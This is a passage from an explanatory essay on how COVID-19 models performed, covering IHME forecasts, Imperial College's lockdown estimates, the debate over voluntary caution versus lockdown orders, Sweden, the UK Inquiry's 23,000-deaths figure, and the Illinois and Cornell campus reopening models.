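Coverage improved in April mainly because IHME widened the intervals. The central predictions did not become more accurate, and Marchant and colleagues doubted that such wide intervals were much use to planners. IHME narrowed the intervals again in its May model, and coverage fell sharply.

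These one-day errors come from noisy data and from intervals too narrow to allow for the noise. Overnight changes in behaviour cannot have caused them, since the people who die tomorrow caught the virus weeks ago. Some of the noise may be clerical, because offices tend to record fewer deaths around weekends. On Monday 30 March and Saturday 2 May, far more states recorded deaths below their intervals than above them, and on Tuesday 31 March the pattern reversed. Other modellers also struggled to predict daily deaths. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) tested four models on New York and found that only 10.2% of predictions came within 10% of the recorded number.

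### The dispute over the method

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, criticized the method itself in mid-April, calling it a statistical model "with no epidemiologic basis". They thought IHME was probably wrong to assume that distancing would work equally well everywhere and remain effective. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early, so the places with the most complete curves were poor guides to the United States.

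They also compared the method to Farr's law, an old rule that epidemics rise and fall along a bell curve. Several curves can fit the early data equally well but imply very different totals. They used New York as an example of the resulting instability. On 27 March, IHME projected 10,243 deaths there, and three days later it projected 15,546.

IHME replied in the press. Theo Vos, a professor there, said in a story carried by KQED that such changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". He added that data from outside the United States were making the team more confident about the shape of the curve. IHME also said it had always intended to revise its projections as data came in.

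Vos was right about the revision, because the first New York interval ran from 5,167 to 26,444. But New York had recorded about 33,000 deaths by 21 September, above the top of both intervals. Although the forecasts ended seven weeks before that date, the state's demand for intensive care had peaked on 10 April, so deaths in those seven weeks are unlikely to explain the gap. His confidence in the shape was even less justified, given how slowly deaths fell nationally.

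Members of IHME later wrote that relatively simple statistical models were enough to capture the general patterns of transmission at that early stage. This defence is reasonable for the rise and the peak, but not for a forecast that ran to August. Jewell and colleagues had suggested that the model might be reliable only in the short term.

### Restrictions that return at a threshold

The model that IHME introduced on 4 May still fitted a curve to deaths, but then fed the result into an SEIR model. On 29 May the team replaced the bell curve with a flexible one that could follow deaths whether they rose or fell. The model now represented transmission explicitly, so the modellers could raise or lower it according to what they expected people and governments to do.

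Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, used this version to make projections from 22 September 2020 to the end of February 2021. In their reference scenario, a state brings back restrictions for six weeks once daily deaths pass 8 per million people. This threshold was the 90th percentile of the death rates at which states had previously imposed measures. Most earlier measures had come at lower death rates, so under this rule governments act later than they usually had.

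| Scenario | Deaths by 28 February 2021 | Uncertainty interval | Peak daily deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| States go on lifting restrictions | 1,053,206 | 759,693–1,452,397 | 36.8 |
| Restrictions return at 8 per million | 511,373 | 469,578–578,347 | 9.0 |
| The same, with 95% of people wearing masks | 381,798 | 336,479–421,953 | 5.7 |

Changing the assumption about how governments would respond halves the projected total deaths and cuts the peak by three quarters. The intervals of the first two scenarios don't overlap. Each interval assumes that governors follow that scenario's rule, so the range around 511,373 leaves out the largest uncertainty in the forecast, which was whether they would.

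The official count passed 500,000 in late February 2021, so the reference total was close. This is weak evidence for the rule, because errors in several assumptions can cancel. The figure for mask use may have been one such error. Reiner and colleagues put it at 49% in September, counting people who said that they always wore a mask in public. Magness (2020) objected in a letter to the journal that YouGov surveys had shown 75–80% since July, which would leave much less room for masks to save further lives. The gap may come as much from different survey questions as from different dates. A model that includes behaviour depends on measurements of it, and in this case even the current level of mask use was disputed.

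### How IHME compared with other models

Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, screened 386 models and found seven that covered at least five countries and had dated public records of their forecasts. The comparison was not independent, because members of IHME's forecasting team, including Murray, carried it out and IHME's model was one of the seven.

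Among models released in October 2020, the median error in cumulative deaths grew from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at twelve. At six weeks IHME had the second-lowest error, 9.4%, behind a model from the University of Southern California at 6.9%. These percentages make every model look better at predicting new deaths than it was, because cumulative deaths include those that occurred before the forecast. If a country has had 100,000 deaths and a model predicts 20,000 more but 10,000 occur, the prediction of new deaths is off by 100%, while the cumulative error is about 9%.

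*Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020) was less favourable to IHME. It compared its own model with IHME's on state deaths 12 days ahead, on six dates from May to September, and IHME had the larger average error every time. On 25 August, IHME's average error was 106.3 deaths per state, against 36.3 for the paper's model. The groups behind this comparison and the more favourable one each had their own model among those compared.

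Friedman and colleagues also concluded that SEIR and other transmission models tend to overestimate. Such models usually left out behavioural feedback, which they suggest keeps real epidemics from doubling for long. This explanation is plausible, but their numbers only partly support the claim that the models overestimate. In the preprint of their comparison (2020), they found that Imperial College's July forecasts, from a successor to the work behind Report 9, overestimated deaths by 47.7% at six weeks. Among the October models, two built on SEIR equations underestimated deaths by 9% to 10%, and IHME's, also partly an SEIR model by then, showed little bias. The claim about transmission models in general rests largely on published models that did not qualify for the comparison.

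Imperial's baseline assumed that current mobility and restrictions would persist, so scoring it as a forecast tests that assumption along with the rest of the model. The 47.7% figure doesn't isolate the error caused by that assumption, because the largest overestimates in those months came from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and death records in much of sub-Saharan Africa were poor. Behaviour also didn't explain every large error. Many models released in the autumn didn't explicitly account for the seasons and projected flat or falling deaths in the northern hemisphere just before the winter surge.

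## Lockdown orders, voluntary caution and rival explanations of the first wave

Europe's first wave ended with most people still uninfected. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated that between 3.2% and 4.0% of people in 11 European countries had been infected by 4 May 2020, when lockdowns began to lift. Something had cut transmission far below the level in the unmitigated projections. Changed behaviour is the obvious explanation, but people may have changed their behaviour because governments ordered them to or because they were afraid, and other explanations don't involve behaviour.

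### The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted

Most infections in spring 2020 never showed up in a test, so Flaxman and colleagues, a group at Imperial College that included Ferguson, estimated infections from deaths. Given the share of infected people who die and how long that takes, one day's deaths indicate how many people caught the virus some weeks earlier. The daily infection numbers then give Rt.

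In their model, Rt changes only on days when a government introduces one of five measures: encouraging social distancing, telling people with symptoms to isolate, closing schools, banning public events, and lockdown. For each country,

Rt = R0 × exp(−α₁I₁ − … − α₅I₅ − βI*)

Each I is 0 before its measure starts and 1 afterwards. Each α sets the strength of its measure and is the same in every country. I* changes from 0 to 1 when a country introduces its last measure, usually the lockdown, and β gives that measure an extra effect that can differ between countries.

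On average the reproduction number fell by 82%, from 3.8 to 0.66. In the model, lockdown alone reduced it by 81% (95% credible interval 75% to 87%). The other measures were introduced too close together for the team to separate their effects.

The team reran the model with each country's reproduction number held at its starting value and estimated that 3.1 million deaths had been averted by 4 May (2.8 to 3.5 million). According to Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), 470,000 of the averted deaths were in the United Kingdom, close to Report 9's projection for an epidemic that nobody tried to slow. Both figures assume that nobody would have become more careful. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, so a total of 3.2 million deaths at Report 9's fatality rate of 0.9% would require about 95% of the population to have caught the virus by early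 May.

Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the counterfactual "illustrative only" and writing that Rt would have fallen even without government measures, so the model overestimates the deaths that would have occurred. The model also leaves out the extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, which lowers its estimate. The caveat was not widely repeated. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman said that the measures "have saved about 3.1 million lives". According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state later used the paper in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 people.

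### Uneven susceptibility

The simple SEIR model treats everybody as equally likely to catch the virus. But some people are more susceptible or meet many more people, and they tend to be infected first. Once they are immune, the remaining people are, on average, less likely to catch it than the population was at the start, so Rt falls faster than the simple model predicts for the same number of infections.

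Suppose again that R0 = 2.4, but that a quarter of the population is 2.5 times as susceptible as the average and everyone else is half as susceptible as the average. When the epidemic stops growing, 78% of the more susceptible group and 26% of the less susceptible group have caught the virus. That is 39% of the whole population, compared with 58% if everyone is equally susceptible. The threshold is lower still if the more susceptible people also have more contacts.

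A model that ignores such differences will therefore overstate the deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic, and may attribute to distancing a decline that immunity helped to cause. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a review that argues against lockdowns, cites an analysis by Colombo and colleagues that allowed for individual differences in susceptibility or contacts. Their model fitted the data better than Flaxman's and predicted deaths 14 days ahead more accurately. It estimated that 132,400 lives were saved, compared with 3.1 million in Flaxman's model.

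Immunity is a weak explanation for the spring decline, though, because few people had caught the virus. In the example above, infecting 4% of the population lowers Rt by about 7%, whereas the actual fall was 82%. The differences between countries also seem inconsistent with immunity as the cause. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 8% of Belgians and only 0.85% of Germans had caught the virus by 4 May, yet Rt was lower in Germany (0.71) than in Belgium (0.82). These shares depend on the fatality rate that the team assumed, but a large antibody survey in Spain closely matched the model's estimate for that country.

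England also had a second wave. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that the virus had infected 22% of Londoners by December 2020, despite months of restrictions. If Colombo and colleagues are right, an epidemic that nobody resisted would have killed only about twice as many Europeans by 4 May as actually died, and so would have infected less than a tenth of the population. It is hard to see why the epidemic would have slowed everywhere at so low a level of infection when it continued well past that level in London.

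Immunity from the first wave did matter later. Knock and colleagues estimated that Rt was 0.88 in the middle of England's second lockdown, in November, and would have been 1.05 without that immunity. Without this 16% reduction, infections would have been growing instead of declining. Unevenness is also a good reason to distrust the figure of 3.1 million, though a difference as moderate as the one in the example would lower it by only about an eighth.

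### Bad data and wrong assumptions

Critics such as the epidemiologist John Ioannidis blamed poor data and wrong assumptions for much of the failure of COVID-19 forecasting. Both caused large errors, as the early American forecasts show, but they don't explain why Britain's deaths stayed so far below 510,000.

Report 9 assumed an R0 of 2.4 and a fatality rate of 0.9%. With far more data, Knock and colleagues estimated an R0 of 2.8 for England and a fatality rate of 1.00% at the start of the first wave. In the simplest model, these later values raise the projected deaths by about 17%. Both sets of numbers come from Imperial College, but even a fatality rate of 0.6%, which the statistician Simon Wood uses as a mid-range value, gives about 340,000 deaths, many times the toll of the first wave.

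Nearly all of the gap between the unmitigated projections and the first wave came from changes in behaviour. Errors about the virus do not explain the gap, and immunity explained very little of it in spring. It is harder to say how much of the change in behaviour was a response to lockdown orders.

### What the model assigns to lockdown

Flaxman's model accounts for growing immunity but has no term for people who avoid each other because they see the risk. If people grew more cautious during March, the model can only attribute the resulting fall in transmission to whichever measures governments introduced around the same time. *The lockdown effect* criticizes several studies for neglecting such voluntary changes.

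Sweden introduced four of the five measures but no lockdown, and its Rt still fell below 1. In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) found that the model fitted this by giving Sweden's ban on public events about the same effect as a lockdown elsewhere. In the other ten countries, a ban on public events reduced Rt by less than 2% on average. The difference more likely arose because β, the extra effect of the last measure, absorbed the effect of everything else Swedes were doing, as there is no good reason to think that cancelling events works so much better in Sweden. In the other countries the last measure was usually the lockdown, so the same could have happened there.

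When Flaxman and colleagues let the effect of lockdown vary freely between countries, they found it was still large in every one. This addresses the concern that a few countries drove the result, but not the objection from Soltesz and colleagues. If the model attributed the effect of voluntary caution to lockdown, lockdown would appear to have a large effect in every country too.

A lockdown can't have caused a decline that began before it, so timing offers another test. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, also worked back from deaths, but let infections follow any smooth curve instead of allowing changes only on policy dates. He found that fatal infections in the UK were already falling before the first full day of lockdown on 24 March. In Sweden they probably peaked only a day or two later than in the UK. When Wood put a smoothly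 varying Rt into Flaxman's own model, Rt also fell below 1 before the UK lockdown. The original version treats a few large jumps in Rt as more likely than several small ones, which makes a gradual decline hard to detect.

Smoothing can also make infections appear to peak too early. Wood simulated an epidemic in which infections doubled every three days until lockdown and then dropped immediately to a fifth of their peak. His method placed the peak two or three days before lockdown instead of one day before, so he tried relaxing the smoothing around lockdown. People who caught the virus in hospital may also distort the estimated dates in either direction. Wood states that his results do not show that lockdown had no effect, and his estimate of the reproduction number fell further after it.

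Other data conflict about the days before the lockdown. *Analysis of temporal trends in potential COVID-19 cases reported through NHS Pathways* found that calls and online reports of possible COVID-19 fell in every English region from 18 March. Symptoms take about five days to appear, so the fall would put the peak in infections before the government advised people to avoid contact. It seems more likely that people changed how readily they reported symptoms.

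Confirmed cases suggest that the epidemic began to shrink later, and that voluntary measures slowed it but did not reverse it. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used tests from hospitals and public health laboratories in England to find when growth changed, allowing up to three weeks for a measure to show up in the data. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first, then by about 6% a day, a slowdown the team attributes to the voluntary measures announced on 16 March. After the lockdown took effect, cases shrank by about 4% a day.

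It is still unsettled whether infections in England were slowly rising or slowly falling just before lockdown. But even in Arnold and colleagues' figures, which are less favourable to voluntary caution, more than half of the total fall in the growth rate came before the lockdown took effect. Part of that early fall was a response to the government, which had advised people to keep apart a week before it ordered them to.

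### American counties on either side of a border

Researchers can compare people within one country who faced the same epidemic under different rules. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone location data on customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses from March to mid-May 2020. They compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but in counties with different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns were under a stay-at-home order and the Iowa towns were not.

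Visits to businesses fell by about 60% between early March and mid-April. Goolsbee and Syverson compared only businesses in the same zone and week, and found that lockdown orders explained 7 percentage points of that drop. A simple comparison of weeks with and without an order would have attributed nearly all of it to the orders.

Several other findings suggest that fear caused most of the remaining drop in visits. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect, and they fell more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. Customers avoided the busiest shops in each industry more than quiet ones. When counties repealed their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. The result was nearly the same in zones that bordered a place with no order as in zones where the orders came at different times.

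The 7 points measure what an order added to everything else affecting behaviour. National guidelines affected both sides of a border, and so did news that the neighbouring state had locked down, so their effects count as voluntary in this comparison. The data cover only businesses, but the virus also spreads in homes, schools and offices.

Even if the split were exactly right for all contacts, orders could account for more than a tenth of the lives saved. In the example with R0 = 2.4, a 60% cut in contacts brings Rt down to 0.96. Without the 7 points attributed to orders, the cut is 53%, Rt is 1.13 and the epidemic keeps growing. After eight generations, daily infections are 3.6 times as high as with the orders.

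The same example shows why there is no single correct share, because the effect of the orders depends on what people would have done without them. If nobody reacts, the virus eventually infects 88% of the population. If people voluntarily cut their contacts by 53% throughout, it infects about 22%, and the orders can prevent almost all of those infections, sparing about a fifth of the population. If nobody is cautious and the orders alone reduce contacts by 7%, the virus still infects 85%, so the orders spare only 3% of the population. Flaxman's counterfactual and Report 9's reference case both assume that people would not have changed their behaviour without the orders.

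### Sweden

Sweden came closest to a national test of going without a lockdown, although it did restrict public life. Wood cites a projection by Walker and colleagues of around 40,000 deaths there under a policy broadly like the one Sweden adopted. That is about 390 deaths per 100,000 people, more than four times the rate that Knock and colleagues estimate for England's first wave. Sweden's actual first-wave deaths were in the thousands. The most likely reason for the gap, as with Report 9's mitigation scenarios, is that people were more careful than the rules required.

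Voluntary caution and mild restrictions were enough to turn Sweden's epidemic around, but this does not make the Swedish policy a success, because a stricter one might have done it sooner. *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* (Mishra, Scott and colleagues, 2021) counts Sweden, like the United Kingdom, among the European countries with the worst mortality per head. Wood notes that Sweden's economy shrank less than Britain's in 2020, with GDP falling by about 2.9% compared with about 9.9%.

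A study quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) compared the growth in cases in eight countries that ordered people to stay at home and closed businesses with growth in Sweden and South Korea, which did neither. Restrictions of some kind slowed growth significantly in nine of the ten countries, but the study found no clear additional benefit from the mandatory ones. With so few countries, it could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter. South Korea also had early mass testing, so it is a poor guide to what Spain or Britain could have expected from milder rules. Recorded cases are also a weak basis for such comparisons. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* argues that a finding deserves much more trust when several indicators, such as infections and deaths, agree.

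### England, one week earlier

In Britain, the question of who caused the change in behaviour became a public dispute over one estimate. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry gave it in the summary of its Module 2 report, on political decision-making. The Inquiry wrote that modelling "has established" that England would have had 48% fewer deaths by 1 July 2020, or about 23,000 fewer, if the government had imposed a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March, one week earlier than it did.

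The figure comes from Knock and colleagues and from Ferguson's evidence. Knock and colleagues fitted a detailed SEIR model to English data on deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibodies, then reran it with earlier and later lockdowns. *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, an earlier version by Knock, Whittles and colleagues, gave a different percentage. Arnold and colleagues later made their own estimate by shifting the dates of the voluntary measures and the lockdown together.

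| Estimate | Modelled deaths | Deaths if a week earlier (95% interval) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues, preprint | 36,700 | 15,700 (8,900–26,800) | 57% |
| Knock and colleagues, published | 48,600 | 25,600 (15,900–38,400) | 47% |
| Arnold and colleagues | 46,400 | 12,000 (8,900–14,800) | 74% |

Arnold and colleagues count deaths up to 1 June, the others up to 1 July. The preprint used only deaths in hospitals and care homes, and the published version added deaths elsewhere. This helps to explain why the percentage fell although the number of lives saved rose slightly, from 21,000 to 23,000. The published interval corresponds to about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths out of 48,600, a range much larger than the difference between versions. All these figures cover only the first wave, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second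 wave unless the autumn measures also came sooner.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the United Kingdom, wrote to the Inquiry about the summary. Its director general, Ed Humpherson, objected that "established" overstated the certainty of a modelled result. He also raised the more basic problem that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Ferguson had confirmed this when the regulator asked what the model assumed, but the published paper had not said so explicitly. The 23,000 figure therefore comes from a scenario in which voluntary distancing began around 9 March and lockdown around 16 March, not the summary's scenario, in which the country did nothing different until 16 March.

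At the growth rates Arnold and colleagues found, a week of fast growth (21% a day) multiplies daily cases by 3.8, and a week of slower growth (6% a day) multiplies them by 1.5. Taking both steps a week earlier removes a week of the fast growth, whereas moving only the lockdown removes a week of the slower growth and adds a week of decline. By a rough calculation from these figures, an earlier lockdown alone would have cut cases by a little over a third, about half the reduction from moving both steps.

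The split in Knock's model may be different, and that model has its own critics. Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt it in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* to examine the finding that only full lockdowns brought the reproduction number below 1. According to Wood, once they removed some of the model's strong assumptions about the first lockdown, its results agreed with his own, in which infections were already falling before that lockdown began. If that is right, moving the lockdown alone would have saved even fewer lives.

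The UK Covid-19 Inquiry replied on 19 February in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), a letter from its secretary, Ben Connah. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He said the Inquiry had since tightened its checks on statistics in summaries. On the voluntary measures, he wrote that the paper had not made its assumption clear and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". He added that the main report explains that such modelling is uncertain and depends on assumptions. He also wrote that the Inquiry had drawn on all the evidence, not just this model, in finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier.

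That finding may well hold, since the regulator did not question it and any delay does harm when an epidemic grows by a fifth every day. But the regulator's objection was about what the number measures, and the reply treats it as one about uncertainty. The 23,000 is an estimate of what England would have gained if both the advice and the order had come a week sooner, so it can't be used to say what the order alone would have achieved.

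## Reopening university campuses in autumn 2020

The dispute over the 23,000 figure was partly about what people in England would have done without an order, which nobody could measure. Universities that tested everyone once or twice a week in autumn 2020 had much better data. They found most infections within days, and they knew who was skipping tests. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and Cornell University both reopened on the advice of their own modellers, whose models included student behaviour. Cornell ended the term with about as many infections as its modellers had projected in their central scenario, but Illinois passed its projection for the whole term within two weeks of the start of classes.

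### The Illinois model

*Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) describes the Illinois model, which simulated 46,850 students, teachers and workers around the campus and the town. The simulated students followed real class timetables from autumn 2019 and spent the rest of their day in libraries, cafes, restaurants and dormitories. The modellers also assumed that about 7,000 students would go to bars or parties on Thursdays and at weekends, and that a tenth of dormitory residents would go to a party in their building every night.

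The chance of infection depended on how much virus a person breathed in. An infectious student gave off 150 units of virus an hour at a loud party, compared with 4 in a quiet classroom. Small droplets spread through the whole room, while large ones reached only people within two metres. If both people wore masks, transmission halved.

The university used the model mainly to decide how often to test. Testing reduces transmission by sending people into isolation while they are still infectious. Ranoa and colleagues used an estimate of how infectious a person is on each day after infection to calculate the share of infectiousness that comes before isolation. That share is about 70% with one test a week and about 45% with two. Two tests a week would therefore reduce a reproduction number of 3 to about 1.35, which is still too high to stop cases from growing. According to Deccan Herald's *University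 of Illinois had a COVID-19 plan but students partied on*, administrators had originally planned weekly tests and changed to two a week because of the model.

In the full simulation, masks and distancing left the reproduction number above 1. Adding two tests a week cut it to 0.35, and adding contact tracing and a phone app that warned people of exposure cut it further, to 0.19. These results assumed everyone complied with testing, isolation and quarantine. With 60% compliance, the full programme still cut the reproduction number to 0.5.

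Knight (2020) reported in *College Professors Made Models Showing How Bad COVID-19 Would Be on Campus* that the model showed the university could keep cases below 500 for the whole term. The team also forecast that 270 students would arrive already infected, with a range of 180 to 360 (Elbanna, Wong and colleagues, 2020, *Entry screening and multi-layer mitigation of COVID-19 cases*). The university found 288. This forecast depended only on the number of students and the prevalence of the virus, not on what students would do next. The team expected the initial bump in cases to die away over about 20 days.

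### The outbreak

Classes began on 24 August. In the University of Illinois' *Increased enforcement of COVID-19 safety guidelines*, the chancellor told undergraduates on 2 September that the university had found more than 400 new cases since classes began and that new cases were on course to double every seven days. Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* reports that nearly 800 students had tested positive by 3 September, more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving. Knight puts the count at more than 1,800 by 13 September.

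Doubling every seven days means an Rt of about 1.6 to 1.9 if a generation of infections takes 5 to 6.5 days. The model's Rt was 0.19, or 0.5 with patchy compliance.

Goldenfeld, the physicist who led the modelling with the engineer Ahmed Elbanna, said on 2 September that the team had not modelled students who attended or hosted parties knowing they were infected. There is some evidence that this happened. The University of Illinois College of Veterinary Medicine's *COVID Lessons Learned from College Campuses* (2020) relays contact tracers' accounts of students who tested positive and then threw parties, and of others who sought out infected friends to "get it over with". CU-CitizenAccess reported complaints alleging that a fraternity party on 1 September had more than 200 guests, several of whom knew they were infected.

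Critics thought the team should have predicted this. Miller (2020) made the point in his headline, *UIUC blames “a few irresponsible students” for completely predictable behavior*. When the university presented the model before term, it named three things that could change the predictions: better methods, the prevalence of the virus in the wider population, and the state's reopening plan. The list, as the University of Illinois News Bureau gives it, doesn't include student compliance. Elbanna and colleagues did warn that failing to follow isolation rules could be "very destructive", but they posted their paper on the day the university imposed restrictions.

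### Why a few people could matter so much

Suppose that a share f of infected students refuse to isolate and that each of them infects m other people. Everybody else infects 0.19 others on average, as in the model's full programme. The average for all infected students is then

R = 0.19 × (1 − f) + m × f

The table shows how large f must be for R to reach 1, and the corresponding number of students among the 288 who arrived infected. The values of m are illustrative, though 3 is roughly the model's average with no precautions.

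| People infected by each student who refuses to isolate | Share of infected students needed for R = 1 | Out of 288 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 83 |
| 10 | 8% | 24 |
| 20 | 4% | 12 |

Two dozen people who each infect ten others are enough to stop the epidemic from shrinking. If about one infected student in six infected that many, the epidemic would grow as the chancellor described.

Even this understates the problem, because infected people who go to parties mostly infect other partygoers, while the calculation assumes they infect students at random. If infected partygoers each infect more than one other partygoer, infections among them will grow however careful everyone else is, at least until the group starts to run out of uninfected people. The average compliance rate for the whole campus is therefore of little use in predicting this growth.

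The team had modelled parties, masks and droplets in considerable detail, but the omission also mattered because testing helps only if people act on a positive result. A student who ignores the result is as infectious as one who never took the test.

Defiant partygoers are probably not the whole explanation, however. Elbanna and colleagues had assumed that results would come back within five hours and noted that the initial bump would fade more slowly if they took longer. Over the term the average was 11.2 hours. Testing records also suggest that only about 60% of students complied closely with the testing schedule, so the lapses went well beyond the "small number of students" whom the chancellor blamed. (Missing a test is of course much less serious than hosting a party while infected.)

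In October the team reran the model and found that the case counts could generally be reproduced with compliance between 50% and 70%, depending on how many infections came from outside the campus. Because compliance was fitted to the case counts, the estimate can also reflect other errors in the model, such as assuming that students were isolated faster than they were. Since 60% compliance was supposed to give a reproduction number (Rt) of 0.5, generally low compliance can't by itself explain an Rt well above 1. Either the lapses were concentrated among the most sociable students or something else in the model was wrong.

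### How the Illinois term ended

On 2 September the university told undergraduates to limit themselves to essential activities for two weeks. These included classes, work, shopping and religious services, but not social gatherings. Students in buildings with many cases had to take three tests a week, and staff texted infected students to reach them faster. The university threatened immediate suspension for anyone who broke isolation.

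The share of tests that were positive fell from 2.86% on 30 August to 0.25% on 12 September. The peak came three days before the restrictions, so the restrictions can't have caused the start of the decline, although a single day's rate is noisy. Ranoa and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the measures. Students did change their behaviour. The University of Illinois Division of Public Safety's *Party calls decrease as students collaborate to stop virus spread* (2020) counted 114 complaints about loud parties in the first week of term and 44 in a week in mid-September. More than half of those 44 parties were within the rules.

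Cases rose and fell three more times that autumn. The university kept its classrooms open, ran more than a million tests and finished the term on 23 December with 0.16% of tests positive. Nobody in the campus community went to hospital with COVID-19 or died of it.

By that standard the plan worked, but the projected number of cases was far too low. Ranoa and colleagues' analysis of virus levels includes 2,903 people who tested positive within a week of a negative test, so the total was more than five times the projection. Even when the epidemic was under control, Rt was often around 0.75 to 0.85, much closer to 1 than expected from the model.

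The team, most of whom worked for the university, also claims that the programme benefited the surrounding county. The county had less than a quarter of the deaths expected from a comparison with other university counties. Recorded cases were only about a third lower than expected, but mass testing inflates that count. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference in deaths the programme explains.

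### Cornell and the alternative of teaching online

Cornell's modellers considered what would happen if the university did not reopen. Many students had already signed leases in Ithaca, the small town where Cornell has its main campus, and a survey found that many planned to come back even if all classes were online. Reopening would bring more students to town but let the university impose strict rules, whereas if it stayed closed it would have little power to make the students who came back take tests or avoid parties.

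The claim that reopening would be safer attracted national attention, while other universities, such as Duke, decided to leave more students at home (*Administration Defends Reopening Plan, Even As Peers Do Otherwise*, The Cornell Daily Sun, 2020). *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (Frazier, Cashore and colleagues, 2022) sets out the argument behind the claim. Its SEIR model has separate groups for different kinds of students and employees, and added compartments for quarantine and isolation. It is much simpler than the Illinois model and does not represent bars or droplets.

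The modellers knew their inputs were poor. In their central scenario, about 250 people would catch the virus during the autumn term, but moving just one of several inputs across its plausible range changed the total by more than 500. They therefore drew 200 combinations of inputs at random from these ranges and ran the model for both options with each combination. Reopening led to fewer infections in almost every case. In the exceptions, infections were low under both options and the difference was small.

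If the virus spreads easily among students, reopening goes badly, but the virus also spreads easily among students who live in town and take classes online. The result depended more on whether those students took the tests they were offered than on how many of them came back.

Cornell reopened with about three quarters of its students, and fewer than 250 people caught the virus that autumn. Frazier and colleagues call the close match with their central scenario "accidental". It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the version of that scenario they published in June 2020 used more cautious values for three important inputs and so projected more infections. In February 2021, Frazier said that reality had been better than expected (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Engineers Adjust Spring Reopening Model Based on Fall Outcomes*, 2021).

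Using the autumn's data, the team estimated that an online term would have done as well as the in-person one only if more than 80% of returning students had kept taking tests throughout. Nobody can check this directly because the online term did not happen, and the estimate comes from the same model. But it seems plausible, given that close compliance at Illinois was only about 60% when tests were compulsory.

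Cornell's model also did not account for members of fraternities, sororities and sports teams spreading the virus much more than other students. The modellers did not recognise this until the data came in. Testing these students more often would have prevented more infections for the same number of tests. Cornell started testing them three times a week in the spring.

### Could the plan work, or how many cases?

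Goldenfeld told Quanta Magazine that his team built the model to see whether a set of measures could work, not to predict the number of cases on a given day in November. Frazier defended Cornell's model in nearly the same way, saying that its goal was to inform decisions. This is a good defence when the choice is between policies, because an error that affects both options in the same direction often leaves their order unchanged. If some students at Illinois ignore positive results, weekly and twice-weekly testing both prevent fewer infections than the model projected, but twice-weekly testing still prevents more, so the model ranked the two options correctly even though its case numbers were far too low.

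The defence is less convincing for the decision to reopen. A plan works, in Goldenfeld's sense, if it keeps the reproduction number below 1, so the absolute level of that number matters. The Illinois model put it far below 1, but in the first weeks of term it was well above 1. Elbanna and colleagues also made a forecast when they wrote that the initial bump "will be contained" by the planned measures. The university contained it only after adding restrictions that were not in the original plan.

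Cornell's modellers did not necessarily understand students better, since their model also assumed that everyone who tested positive would go into isolation. As term began, Frazier said that the team was "holding our breath" and urged people to comply, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *As Classes Begin, Cornell’s Reopening Model Is Put to the Test* (2020). The assumption turned out to be roughly true at Cornell, where students largely followed the rules and the university could isolate people in a hotel on campus, but false at the other university.

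More behavioural detail would not necessarily have improved the Illinois forecast. In some national models, people become more cautious as deaths rise, but nobody on the campus died, so including that response would not have changed it. The modellers needed to know whether a few dozen infected students would keep socialising, and there was little data on that before term began.

Frequent testing gave both universities a way to recover from such mistakes. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Rebecca Lee Smith, an epidemiologist on the Illinois team, argued that testing had found the problem early, so the restrictions did not mean it had failed. Cornell's modellers had simulated rules from the start that would close the campus if cases passed a threshold. Cornell needed to change course in August 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading and almost all students were vaccinated. Based on their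 model, the modellers had recommended testing vaccinated students once a week, but cases rose quickly as students returned. Cornell tested the most sociable groups more often, enforced the testing rules more strictly and hired more contact tracers, and daily cases then fell sharply.

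## Scored weekly forecasts in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A model of one campus in one term can be checked against only one outcome, so a close match like Cornell's can be luck. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected enough forecasts to separate luck from skill. A University of Massachusetts Amherst laboratory and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched it in April 2020. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams predicted the same quantities in the same format before anyone knew the outcome, so researchers could compare the forecasts with each other and with later data.

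### How the Hub worked

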